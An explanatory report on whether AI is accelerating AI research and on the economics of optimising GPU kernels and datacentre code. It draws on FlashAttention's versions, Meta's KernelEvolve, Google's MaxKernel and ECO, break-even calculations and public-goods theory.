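METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

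Another possible explanation for the faster pace is large-scale reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models also became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three of four measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be the same effect, a year later. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably influenced the start of the acceleration, but thinks AI assistance is now the main cause.

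If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than 2×. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on both training compute and methods, so doubling the rate of capability progress without faster compute growth requires methods to improve more than twice as fast. With the growth rates used earlier, 5× a year for training compute and 10× for software, effective compute doubles 5.6 times a year, and software provides 3.3 of those doublings. Doubling the total to 11.3 through software alone takes 9.0 software doublings, 2.7 times as many as before.

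Better methods depend on experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra uses 2× to 3× for the methods, which gives 4× to 9× for the researchers. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10×, close to the 12× that Anthropic's staff report informally.

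These figures also suggest that a shortage of chips for experiments slows AI-assisted research less than Anthropic had thought. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40×, about ten times what it was then seeing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post, offers a guess that researchers working 5 times as fast would be enough. A doubling of progress with a self-reported gain of 12× is closer to Redwood's figure. But self-reported productivity gains are unreliable, and the inference fails if reinforcement learning caused much of the doubling.

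The next year or two of data should help distinguish the explanations. If Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, its progress should continue at roughly the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If advances in AI are speeding up AI research, with returns above 1, the rate should keep rising even without faster growth in computing.

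## How long a gain lasts when the hardware changes

Each chip has its own limit on how much faster a kernel can run. When a faster chip arrives, existing kernels usually reach a smaller share of its peak speed, so engineers have room to improve them again. But the new chip also limits how long improvements made for the old one stay useful, whether a person or an AI system found them.

### What depends on the chip

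FlashAttention's main idea, computing attention block by block, works on any accelerator whose arithmetic is fast compared with its main memory. The code that carries out this idea depends on the chip in at least three ways:

- **Instructions.** Each chip has its own commands for multiplying blocks of numbers and moving data, and a later chip may not support them.
- **Memory sizes.** A tile has to fit in on-chip memory. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, notes that a kernel slows down sharply if its tiles are too large, or can't run at all.
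- **Scheduling.** The best order for loading, multiplying and computing the softmax depends on how fast the chip does each of these relative to the others.

Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that implementations of the first FlashAttention might not transfer from one GPU design to another. The problem can arise even between chips of the same generation. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels for NVIDIA's consumer Blackwell chips can't take full advantage of the data-centre versions, which have an extra on-chip memory and a different instruction for multiplying matrices.

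### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

The first FlashAttention reached only 30–50% of the A100's peak rate in the forward pass. FlashAttention-2 reached up to 73% by dividing the work differently among the chip's threads, which made it about twice as fast as the first version on the same hardware.

Dao then ran the same code on an H100, from the Hopper generation that followed the A100's Ampere. The code reached up to 335 trillion operations per second, compared with 230 trillion on the A100. It was about 1.5 times as fast on a chip with 3.2 times the peak rate, so its utilisation fell to about 35%.

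Hopper's Tensor Cores can multiply matrices while other circuits do other work, and a separate unit fetches data from memory. FlashAttention-2 did not explicitly use either feature. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the kernel so that some threads only load data and others only compute. The computing threads take turns in two groups, so one group calculates its softmax while the Tensor Cores multiply matrices for the other.

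Taking turns helps because the softmax needs exponentials, and the H100 can compute only 3.9 trillion of them per second, compared with 989 trillion matrix operations. When each query has 128 columns, attention needs one exponential for every 512 matrix operations, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. Taking turns lets much of that work run during the multiplications, and in one test it raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 trillion operations per second.

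FlashAttention-3 was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass, as Dao had predicted, and reached 75% of the H100's peak. The later conference version of *FlashAttention-3* reports 85%.

This code doesn't run on the B200, a Blackwell GPU, because Blackwell doesn't support Hopper's matrix instructions. A direct translation would also have been poorly balanced. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, one of Hopper's processors takes 2,048 clock cycles for the multiplications and 1,024 for the exponentials. Blackwell halves the time for the multiplications but not for the exponentials, so both now take 1,024 cycles.

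*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., 2026) therefore calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits. Moving 25% of them off the exponential unit cuts its load from 1,024 cycles to 768. The kernel also skips rescaling the partial output unless the running maximum has risen enough to change the scale by more than a factor of 256. It tracks the scale it used, so the final division still gives the right answer.

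In the backward pass, reading and writing on-chip memory is the slowest part, taking 3,328 cycles per block compared with 2,560 for the multiplications. Blackwell lets two groups of threads share the inputs to a multiplication, which reduces the memory time to 2,688 cycles.

| Version | Chip | Previous version's utilisation | New utilisation, best case | Reported speed-up, forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
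| FlashAttention-2 | A100 (Ampere) | 30–50% | 73% | about 2× over FlashAttention |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 (Hopper) | 35% | 75% | 1.5–2.0× over FlashAttention-2 |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 (Blackwell) | does not run | 71% | 1.1–1.3× over cuDNN 9.13 |

The best utilisation barely changed over three chip generations. Each rewrite recovered what was lost in moving to a new chip, so multiplying the three speed-ups would greatly overstate the lasting gain in utilisation.

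Some of the scheduling carried over. FlashAttention-4 keeps the two groups that take turns. It also starts the longest pieces of work first, so that no processor is left with a long piece at the end. Zadouri and colleagues say this ordering works on every GPU design, and on a Hopper chip it raised attention speed by 4–14%, depending on the type of attention.

A kernel can also lose its lead while the chip stays the same. NVIDIA worked with FlashAttention-4's developers to add many of its techniques to cuDNN, and newer versions of cuDNN are about as fast as FlashAttention-4. This brought the speedup to more users.

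The rescaling step shows how quickly designs can change on one chip. FlashAttention-4 usually skips it, while the AVO agent's kernel always rescales to avoid checking whether it needs to. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) removes the step for non-causal attention by replacing the running maximum with a fixed value. Hardware revisions within a generation can also make an optimisation less useful. Blackwell's B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so FlashAttention-4's polynomial helps less on the B300.

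### How much of the value is left

NVIDIA introduced its Ampere GPU architecture in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, about two years apart. Meta uses chips from NVIDIA and AMD as well as its own, and it faces new generations every 12 to 18 months, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper on its AI system for writing kernels.

Suppose a kernel is useful for 24 months from the chip's release, and the chip is equally busy throughout. The share of the value that remains after a delay is then

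remaining value = 1 − delay ÷ useful life

A kernel delivered after 6 months keeps 1 − 6 ÷ 24 = 75% of its value, while one delivered after a week keeps about 99%.

The formula assumes that a kernel becomes worthless when the next chip comes out, but old chips keep running. Zang and colleagues tested new kernels on A100s in 2026, six years after the chip's release. Use also takes time to build up, because customers receive their chips over many months. The table compares three assumed patterns of use. In the second and third, the chips gradually leave service between month 24 and month 60.

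| Delay after release | Constant for 24 months, then none | Constant for 24 months, then a steady decline | Steady rise for 24 months, then a steady decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 6 months | 75% | 86% | 98% |
| 12 months | 50% | 71% | 90% |
| 24 months | 0% | 43% | 60% |

In the last column, a six-month delay loses only about 2.5% of the value, because few of the chips are running in those months. A late kernel can therefore still be worth a lot. The papers on FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 both appeared about two years after NVIDIA introduced the chips they were written for, although FlashAttention-4's code was available earlier. If chip use followed the last column, a kernel delayed by two years would still keep 60% of its value.

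The effect on AI progress fades faster than the cost saving. If the computing power of the AI chips sold keeps growing by about 2.5× a year and no chips leave service, chips more than two years old provide 1 ÷ 2.5² = 16% of the total. A kernel for those chips still saves as many hours, but it speeds up a much smaller share of the world's AI computing. The largest training runs usually move to new chips early, so the kernel may not help them.

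Changes in models can also make a kernel obsolete before the chip is replaced. A faster softmax attention kernel does not speed up a layer that replaces attention with a running summary of the text.

### Whether to wait for faster hardware

If hardware improves fast enough, waiting for the next chip might seem better than working on software for this one. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting observed that compiler improvements double the speed of typical programs only every 18 years, according to Scott, in *On Proebsting's Law*. That is about 4% a year, whereas hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would improve by 59% a year and be about 4,000 times as fast after 18 years. A 2022 blog post, also called *On Proebsting's Law*, quotes Proebsting's suggestion that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity.

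The comparison assumes that old programs speed up along with the hardware. On accelerators, much of the gain depends on rewriting the software. FlashAttention-2's best speed on the A100 was 230 trillion operations per second, and FlashAttention-3's on the H100 was 740 trillion, a 3.2-fold improvement. Moving the old code to the new chip made it about 1.5× faster, and rewriting it gave a further 2.2×. On a logarithmic scale, the rewrite accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. These are peak figures from slightly different tests, so the split is approximate.

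Proebsting was still right that optimisation can't keep pace with hardware for long, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. The rewrites helped mostly by letting programs use the new hardware.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, made a more precise case for waiting in 1999. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that a researcher buys one computer and uses it until the job is done. If the job would take N months on today's computer and the researcher waits s months before buying, then

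months until finished = s + N × 2^(−s ÷ 18)

A job that takes 41.2 months on today's computer would take 26 months on one bought a year later. Including the year of waiting, it finishes after 38 months, about three months sooner. Waiting never helps with a short job, because the time it saves is less than the time spent waiting. The threshold is

threshold = doubling time ÷ ln 2

which is 26 months for a doubling time of 18. Any shorter job finishes earliest if it starts at once.

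The result is similar with recent chips. The peak rate for two-byte numbers rose from 312 trillion operations per second on the A100 to 2,250 trillion on the B200 in about four years. It doubled roughly every 17 months, so the threshold is 24 months. But Gottbrath and colleagues measured computing power at a given price, and newer chips tend to cost more. Assuming a B200 costs twice as much as an A100 did, the doubling time rises to 26 months and the threshold to 37.

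Training runs take months, so developers gain nothing by postponing them until better chips arrive. The case for waiting is even weaker if nobody rewrites the software for the new chips. FlashAttention-2 ran only about 1.5× faster on a new generation of hardware. At that rate, speed doubles every 44 months, and waiting makes a job finish sooner only if the job would take more than five years on current chips.

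Waiting for better training methods makes more sense than waiting for better chips, because methods have been improving faster. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year. Combined with the growth in peak rate per chip, that gives about 16× a year, so a run longer than roughly four months would finish sooner if the developer postponed it. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2× a year, the low end of Ho's range, the threshold is about ten months. Both thresholds apply only if the developer can't adopt new methods once the run has started.

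Speeding up code on existing chips can still be worthwhile. If chips double in speed every 17 months, a kernel that makes a whole program 1.1 times as fast gives the same speedup as about 2.3 months of hardware progress. The developer gets this speedup on chips it has already bought, and may be able to use the same idea on the next generation. Waiting is better mainly when the work would finish too close to the chips' retirement. Otherwise, the decision depends on whether the remaining saving covers the cost, which the next section works out.

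### Portable languages

Porting takes less work when programmers can leave the chip-specific details to a compiler. Triton code describes operations on whole tiles, and the compiler maps those operations onto the chip's threads. Meta can compile the same Triton source for NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA accelerators. It has over 8,000 Triton kernels, which outnumber its CUDA kernels.

Code that compiles on every chip does not necessarily run fast on all of them, and the speed lost by using Triton for attention has grown. In the forward pass, FlashAttention-2 was 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as a Triton version on the A100, FlashAttention-3 was up to 1.5 times as fast on the H100, and FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast on the B200. The Triton programs differed between the tests, but the trend is plausible because newer chips rely more on special units that are hard to coordinate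 with a general compiler.

Stashuk and colleagues have since closed this gap with TLX, an extension of Triton that gives programmers more control over the hardware. On a B200, their kernel was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 across 24 cases, although 1.5% slower in the causal forward pass. The kernel follows FlashAttention-4's design for Blackwell, so a programmer moving it to another GPU generation would probably have to reorganise it. TLX makes fast kernels easier to write, but they are less portable than ordinary Triton code.

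Some chips need a different language. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) shows the same simple addition written in CUDA for NVIDIA's GPUs, in AscendC for Huawei's chips and in Pallas for Google's TPUs. Pallas looks like ordinary Python but gives the programmer explicit control over memory. According to *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026), Pallas kernels bypass most of Google's XLA compiler and go through a separate one called Mosaic. A team that wants its best kernels on all three kinds of chip would usually have to write each one three times.

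### AI agents and the cost of porting

At Meta, an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip. If the kernel has a useful life of 24 months and is used constantly, that delay removes only 2% to 8% of its value. Kernels lose more value when they have to wait in a queue. If one expert has to port 20 equally valuable kernels and each takes five weeks, the last is ready after 100 weeks, and on average the kernels keep only half of their value. If an agent ports one a day, they keep about 99%.

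KernelEvolve is designed to remove this queue. It starts from a description of the operation and builds a tree of candidate kernels, each derived from an earlier one. A candidate's score is its speed-up over PyTorch's compiled code, or zero if its output is wrong. The system writes kernels mainly in Triton and uses TLX for chip-specific details. Language models have not been trained on public code for Meta's own chips, so KernelEvolve looks up hardware limits and examples in a knowledge base and adds them to the prompt.

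KernelEvolve cut the time needed to develop a kernel from weeks to hours. Meta tested it on 160 PyTorch operators and three types of hardware, and it produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations. At two to eight weeks per kernel, one expert would need between 18 and 74 years to write them all, although many standard operators are probably simpler than the kernels on which the two-to-eight-week estimate is based.

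The 480 combinations tested correctness, not speed. The speed-ups come from a separate set of kernels for Meta's products and language models, and range from 1.25× for a search operation to 17× for part of a training calculation on MTIA. They are measured against PyTorch code, so the largest ones reflect how slowly that code ran on a new chip rather than an improvement over expert work. Meta describes the kernels as competitive with expert work.

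A correct kernel can be valuable even if it isn't especially fast. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data. If one of these operations has no kernel for MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, the company may have to prepare the data on separate servers and send it over the network. For one model, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with these extra servers, compared with 61 milliseconds when the program that sent the request prepared the data itself. A missing kernel can also prevent a model from running on a new chip at all.

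Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of speed in *MaxKernel*. Their Google system writes Pallas kernels for the TPU v6e, and they left hand-tuned kernels out of its reference material to see whether it could find the optimisations itself. The agent plans a kernel, writes it, tests it, tries different tile sizes and uses timing data to plan the next version. It can't change the tests once the search has begun.

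The team ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 tasks and compared the results with XLA's code:

| Method | Correct kernels | Faster than XLA | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 single attempts | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 1.08× |
| One agent, five rounds (median of five runs) | 48 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 1.39× |
| Best of five agents, five rounds each | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 1.62× |

The averages count a kernel slower than XLA's as 1.0×, which is reasonable if users can keep XLA's version. The 34 successful kernels in the last row therefore averaged about 2.0×, and the other 16 brought no gain. The team also compared eight production kernels with human-written versions. MaxKernel averaged 2.32× over the reference code and the human versions 2.02×, so the agent's kernels were about 15% faster. Wang and colleagues allowed errors of 1% on most tasks and up to 10% on some, so a developer would need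 to check the kernels' accuracy before using them in training.

Systems like these use a language model like a compiler, to turn a description of an operation into code for a particular chip. An ordinary compiler works in seconds and follows fixed rules designed to preserve the program's meaning. An agent can redesign the whole computation, but it takes hours, and the result is only as reliable as the tests. Zang and colleagues found that the speed of its code also varies widely between chips.

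Agents still depend on ordinary compilers because they have to compile every candidate before timing it. FlashAttention-3's forward kernel takes 55 seconds to compile, while FlashAttention-4's, written in a newer Python-based language, takes 2.5 seconds. Compiling 500 candidates in a search would take 7.6 hours at FlashAttention-3's speed and 21 minutes at FlashAttention-4's.

A developer with a new chip can combine all three approaches. Suppose an expert's kernel takes six months to write and then runs a job in 100 chip-hours a month. Ordinary Triton code is available immediately but needs 210 chip-hours a month for the same job, in line with the smaller of FlashAttention-4's leads on the B200. An agent can take one week to write a kernel that needs 125 chip-hours a month. Apart from the 210, these figures are assumptions.

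| Plan | Chip-hours over 24 months |
|---|---|
| Triton throughout | 5,040 |
| Triton for six months, then the expert's kernel | 3,060 |
| Triton for one week, then the agent's kernel | 3,020 |
| Triton for one week, the agent's kernel until month six, then the expert's | 2,570 |

The agent's kernel takes 25% longer to run than the expert's, but it saves slightly more overall because it arrives almost six months earlier. With the agent's kernel already in use, the expert's saves just another 450 chip-hours, compared with 1,980 if the developer had only the Triton version.

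## Deciding whether an optimisation repays its cost

A kernel that arrives in time is worth having only if it saves more than it costs. A firm that counts only its own savings should go ahead if

yearly computing bill × component's share × time saving × useful life in years × chance of success > cost of search, checking, deployment and upkeep

A kernel like the one AlphaEvolve sped up in Gemini's training might account for 5% of a firm's computing bill, and a new version might cut its running time by 18.7%. If the new version is certain to work and stays useful for 1.5 years, a little less than the gap between chip generations, the firm saves 0.05 × 0.187 × 1.5 = 1.4% of one year's computing bill.

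If engineers do the work for an assumed $500,000, the break-even spending is $500,000 ÷ 0.014, or about $36 million a year. If an agent does it for an assumed $20,000, including a person's review, the break-even spending is about $1.4 million a year. On the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, a 1.4% saving would be worth $70 million, 140 times the engineers' cost.

Doubling any factor on the left halves the break-even figure. For a component that takes 50% of the running time, the figure is $3.6 million with engineers and $140,000 with an agent. The share depends on how often the component runs, so a tiny saving per run can be valuable in code that runs constantly. Meta's systems make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day, according to *KernelEvolve*. Saving one microsecond of chip time on each of 100 trillion predictions would free about 27,800 chip-hours a day.

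### Failed searches, upkeep and errors

Searches often fail, as Arsenal's $660 attempt at an attention kernel did. If a search has a 50% chance of success, the break-even spending doubles, because the firm pays for the search either way.

After a successful search, someone has to spend time keeping the new code working as the software around it changes. This is easier if people can read the code, which is partly why Google DeepMind chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning for its data-centre scheduling rule.

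The new code may also contain a silent error, which gives wrong results without crashing. The table includes an assumed upkeep of $40,000 a year and an assumed 5% chance that such an error spoils a training run worth $1 million. These costs arise only if the search succeeds and the firm uses the result.

| Assumptions | Break-even with engineers | Break-even with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certain success, no further costs | $36 million | $1.4 million |
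| 50% chance of success | $71 million | $2.9 million |
| The same, plus upkeep | $76 million | $7.1 million |
| The same, plus the risk of a silent error | $79 million | $10.7 million |

At a 50% chance of success, upkeep and errors add only 11% to the engineers' break-even spending but nearly quadruple the agent's. So once the search is cheap, better tests and simpler code can matter more than making the search even cheaper.

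### What a saved hour is worth

The calculation so far values a saved chip-hour at its price, which is right for a firm that can freely rent more or fewer chips. If chips are scarce, a saved hour is worth whatever the firm can produce with it. Suppose a firm pays $3 per chip-hour and can't get more chips, while customers on its waiting list would bring in $9 per chip-hour after other costs. The saving is then worth three times as much, and the chip spending at which hiring engineers to optimise breaks even falls from $36 million to $12 million.

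If the firm owns its chips and has no other use for them, each chip-hour saved is worth only the cost of its electricity. At an assumed 10 cents an hour, the break-even spending rises to about $1.1 billion. Few large AI developers are now in that position, because demand for computing is growing faster than supply. Google DeepMind likewise presents its scheduling rule as a way to meet growing demand without a matching increase in resources.

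Engineers can be scarce too. Meta (2026) reports that the company's tools were already finding more possible improvements than people had time to make, because new products came first. When engineers are scarce, the cost of an optimisation should include what they could have achieved elsewhere. With a computing bill of $100 million, the example kernel saves $1.4 million and costs $500,000, for a net gain of $0.9 million. If the same engineers could make a net gain of $1.2 million on another project, the firm should choose that project, even though the kernel would pay for itself. An agent that needs only a few hours of their time might let the firm do both.

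### The same trade-off in hardware

Firms face a similar decision when they consider designing a chip for one kind of work. They pay a large fixed cost for the design and gain a benefit from each chip, while ordinary processors keep improving. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, modelled how many chips a firm needs to make before a specialised design pays off.

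Their model compares one specialised chip with the series of ordinary processors that a customer could buy for the same money. Making either kind of chip costs about $50. An ordinary processor also has about $50 of fixed costs, for a total of about $100, and customers replace it every four years. The specialised chip has a fixed cost of $30 million, so if the firm makes a million, each costs $30 + $50 = $80. That is 0.8 times the cost of an ordinary processor, so the same money would pay for 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 years of ordinary processors.

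If ordinary processors improve at a yearly rate g (0.48 for 48%), and the money would pay for T years of them, the specialised chip has to be faster than today's ordinary processor by at least

required speed-up = ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g))

This is the average speed of ordinary processors over those years, relative to today's. With g = 0.48 and T = 3.2, it comes to 2.0. The table shows how many chips the firm needs to make if processors improve at the rates seen in two periods.

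| Speed-up of the specialised chip | At 48% a year (2000–2004) | At 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When ordinary processors improved more slowly, a chip that was modestly faster than them needed a much smaller market to repay its cost. Similarly, a kernel that stays useful for longer can repay its cost on a smaller computing bill.

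The lowest numbers in the table are too optimistic because the model sets no limit on how long a customer keeps a chip. If a firm makes only 15,000 specialised chips, each costs $2,050, as much as 82 years of ordinary processors, and would have to stay in use that long to justify its price. The rule for software avoids this problem by including a useful life.

Rewriting software for a new chip adds to the fixed cost. A program of 100,000 lines costs about $1.1 million to rewrite at Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 per line. Agents that port code cheaply could therefore make specialised chips worthwhile for smaller markets.

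### Common code in Google's data centres

Long before Google used language models to optimise its software, it looked for components that took up enough of its computing to be worth optimising. *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer* (Darago, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2015) measured more than 20,000 of the company's machines over three years. The machines ran thousands of different programs, so speeding up any one program would have saved little overall. But many of the programs relied on the same low-level work, which took up nearly 30% of processor time. Cutting the time for that work by 10% would have saved almost 3% of the total.

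This "datacenter tax" includes compressing data, sending messages between programs and allocating memory. Such code also tends to outlast the programs that use it; Hunter and colleagues (2021) said in a talk that infrastructure stays the same while business logic changes.

*Beyond malloc efficiency to fleet efficiency* (Hunter, Kennelly and colleagues, 2021) describes a new version of Google's memory allocator, the software that decides where in memory each program's data goes. A processor keeps a small table that translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones. Each entry normally covers a small page of memory, but it can also cover a 2-megabyte "hugepage". Google's programs were spending about 20% of their time waiting for translations that were not in the table. The new allocator packs data tightly into hugepages, so each entry covers more of the data a program needs.

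A memory allocator that spends longer choosing where to place data can still make the whole program faster. In one advertising program, a change of this kind raised the allocator's share of processor time from 2.7% to 3.5%, but the program handled 3.4% more requests per second. An evaluator that timed only the allocator would have rejected the change.

The new allocator improved processor performance by an average of 7.7% across eight applications and cut memory use by 2.4%. Hunter and colleagues also tried it on a random 1% of Google's machines, which completed 1.2% more instructions per clock cycle than another 1% that kept the old version. They found that useful work rose by more than this figure suggests. If a fleet costs $1 billion a year to run, even a 1.2% saving is worth about $12 million a year.

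A trial on 1% of machines also limits the cost of a mistake. If the new version had slowed programs by 5%, it would have cost such a fleet about $10,000 a week in the trial, compared with nearly $1 million a week on every machine. Such a trial is good at revealing slowdowns and crashes, but it can miss silent errors unless someone also checks the programs' output.

Google later improved the allocator again. *Characterizing a Memory Allocator at Warehouse Scale* (Zhou, Gogte and colleagues, 2024) reports that the allocator used 4.3% of the fleet's processor time, close to the 5% in the example above. The 50 programs that used it most accounted for only about half of that time, so improving the allocator affected far more of it than rewriting a few programs would have.

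Their changes raised the fleet's throughput by 1.4% and cut its memory use by 3.4%. If the throughput gain had come only from the allocator's own code, that code would have had to run in about a third less time. But the team mainly aimed to speed up other code by placing that code's data better in memory. When a component affects the speed of the code around it, multiplying its share of running time by the reduction in its own running time can greatly understate the benefit of optimising it, so the firm needs to measure whole programs.

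### ECO: thousands of small changes

Much of Google's computing goes to programs that are each too small to justify an engineer's time to optimise. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to optimise this code. The system has made more than 6,400 changes to Google's production code, saving the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores.

ECO starts from a collection of inefficient code patterns that Google's engineers fixed in the past. One example is a list that the program has to keep moving because it outgrows its space. Reserving enough space at the start avoids the moves. ECO measures which functions use the most processor time, searches them for code that resembles a known pattern, and has the model write a fix. It then runs the existing tests and has the model review its own work. An engineer responsible for the code decides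 whether to accept the fix, and monitoring tools check for slowdowns afterwards.

Ordinary code-checking tools can fix the simplest cases. Lin and colleagues compared ECO with one such tool, Clang-Tidy, on six common versions of the list problem. Clang-Tidy could reliably fix one, and ECO could fix all six.

A system like ECO can save more by finding small gains in thousands of places than an expert can by finding large gains in a few, so its individual fixes don't have to match an expert's. On three small test programs, an expert achieved speed-ups of 3.59×, 1.22× and 1.82×. Gemini Pro 1.0, given a simple prompt, typically achieved 1.01×, 1.05× and 1.22×. Google has since replaced that early model in ECO.

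ECO's record also gives real figures for the chance of success. The table covers three kinds of change. A normalised core is a fixed amount of computing, based on the speed of one core on a particular machine.

| Kind of change | Attempts | Reached production | Normalised cores saved | Cores saved per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unnecessary copies of data | 4,959 | 47% | 331,000 | 67 |
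| Avoiding repeated lookups in a table | 1,421 | 15% | 125,000 | 88 |
| Reserving space for lists | 4,035 | 57% | 618,000 | 153 |

Changes to table lookups were about a third as likely to succeed as changes that avoid copying, but they saved more per attempt, so a low success rate alone is not a reason to give up on a target. The savings listed in the table add up to more than a million cores, which is hard to reconcile with the "several hundred thousand" that Lin and colleagues report overall, so the comparison between kinds of change is more useful than the total.

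Generating 10,000 changes costs an estimated $3,000 in model use, or 30 cents per change, assuming ten model calls per change at Gemini 3.1 Pro prices. About 8,200 of the changes in the table passed the automatic checks and went to a reviewer. If we assume each review takes half an hour at $150 an hour, the reviews cost about $615,000, roughly 200 times as much as the model use. Lin and colleagues call the extra load on people and machines negligible, at less than 0.1% of overall resources, but they don't give the cost of building ECO or the salaries of the small team that runs it.

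These costs determine how small a saving is worth pursuing. Assume a core costs $100 a year, a fix lasts 1.5 years, and an engineer needs a day to find and write one, plus the half-hour review. The engineer's fix then costs $1,275, so it has to save at least 8.5 cores to break even, even if it is certain to work. A fix from ECO costs about $75 including review, so with a 50% chance of success it has to save only one core.

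The easiest savings run out, though. Google's remaining opportunities require increasingly complex changes, and when ECO searches for them, it more often flags efficient code as inefficient. Google's team has started using agents to check these candidates before ECO writes a fix, which saves reviewers' time but adds to the cost of each search.

### Errors that tests and reviewers miss

Changes to table lookups were the least reliable, partly because they can alter what a program does in rare cases. Suppose a program stores the smallest number it has seen for each customer. The original code stores a customer's first number as it is. One faulty rewrite always stored the smaller of the new number and the existing entry. But a missing entry in this kind of table counts as 0, so a first number of 7 would be stored as 0, and the program would keep running with the wrong number.

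Google had to reverse fewer than 0.5% of ECO's changes after they reached production. This is strong evidence that the checks catch most errors that cause noticeable problems, but the figure leaves out any errors that nobody noticed.

Human review adds to the cost of an optimisation, and it sometimes also lowers the chance of success because reviewers make mistakes. In one case, ECO proposed a correct fix, but the reviewer asked for a different version, which greatly increased processor use and had to be reverted. In another, the reviewer rejected a change that reserved space for two items, although a later line of code confirmed that there would be exactly two.

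### Meta's efficiency agents

Meta uses agents both to make code faster and to stop it from getting slower. A new feature can accidentally make a service use slightly more computing. A tool called FBDetect finds thousands of these slowdowns a week, some as small as 0.005%. Before Meta used agents, an engineer had to fix the slowdown, undo the feature or accept the extra computing.

An agent now looks up the change that caused the slowdown, applies written advice from experienced engineers and proposes a repair. For example, if a service has started recording too much about its activity, the agent may make it record only a sample. The proposal goes to the person who made the original change. Other agents use the same tools to write improvements that engineers have suggested but not had time to make.

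Meta reports that its efficiency programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power. Assuming 200 megawatts and a price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity alone is worth about $105 million a year, and the programme also frees servers for other work. This shows that optimisation pays at Meta's scale, but not how much the agents added. The programme is older than the agents, and Meta doesn't say how much of the power they recovered or what they cost.

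The clearest evidence for the agents' effect is the time they save in diagnosing a problem, which can take them about 30 minutes, compared with about 10 hours for a person. At an assumed $150 an hour for either, the cost of a diagnosis falls from $1,500 to $75. Undoing a 0.005% slowdown that would have lasted 1.5 years saves 0.0075% of a service's yearly running cost. Before counting the cost of writing and reviewing the repair, that saving covers a person's diagnosis only if the service costs at least $20 million a year to run, compared with $1 million for an agent's.

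## Who pays for components that everyone uses

Google and Meta have such large computing bills that their own savings from optimisation can cover its cost. But most AI developers depend on kernels, libraries and compilers that their competitors also use. A firm that improves one of these and publishes the result gets only part of the benefit, so work that would save the industry money can go undone.

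### Ten firms and one kernel

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and its provider can't stop anyone from using it. A published kernel meets both conditions. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of such a good to provide: keep adding to it until the last addition's benefits to all users together equal its cost. For a single project, Samuelson's condition becomes

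benefit to user 1 + benefit to user 2 + … + benefit to the last user > cost

A firm acting alone compares the cost only with its own savings, as in the break-even rule above.

Suppose a faster kernel costs $1 million to develop and would save each of ten firms $300,000. Together the firms would save $3 million, so the work is worth doing. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose $700,000, so none would develop it. If the ten split the cost, each would pay $100,000 and come out $200,000 ahead. Each would do better still by letting the other nine pay, which is called free-riding.

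Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group is more likely to get a shared benefit if one member gains enough to pay for all of it. If one of the ten firms would save $1.5 million, it pays the full $1 million and still gains $500,000. The other nine save $2.7 million between them and pay nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The group still gets less than would be best for it, because the large firm would turn down a second kernel that costs $2 million and brings the same savings, even though the group would gain a net $2.2 million.

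AI changes the example by making the work cheaper. At $100,000, every firm can afford its own version.

| Situation | Total spent | Total saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal firms, $1 million kernel, nobody pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One large firm pays $1 million and publishes | $1 million | $4.2 million | $3.2 million |
| AI cuts the cost to $100,000, ten equal firms each work privately | $1 million | $3 million | $2 million |
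| AI cuts the cost to $100,000, one of them publishes | $100,000 | $3 million | $2.9 million |

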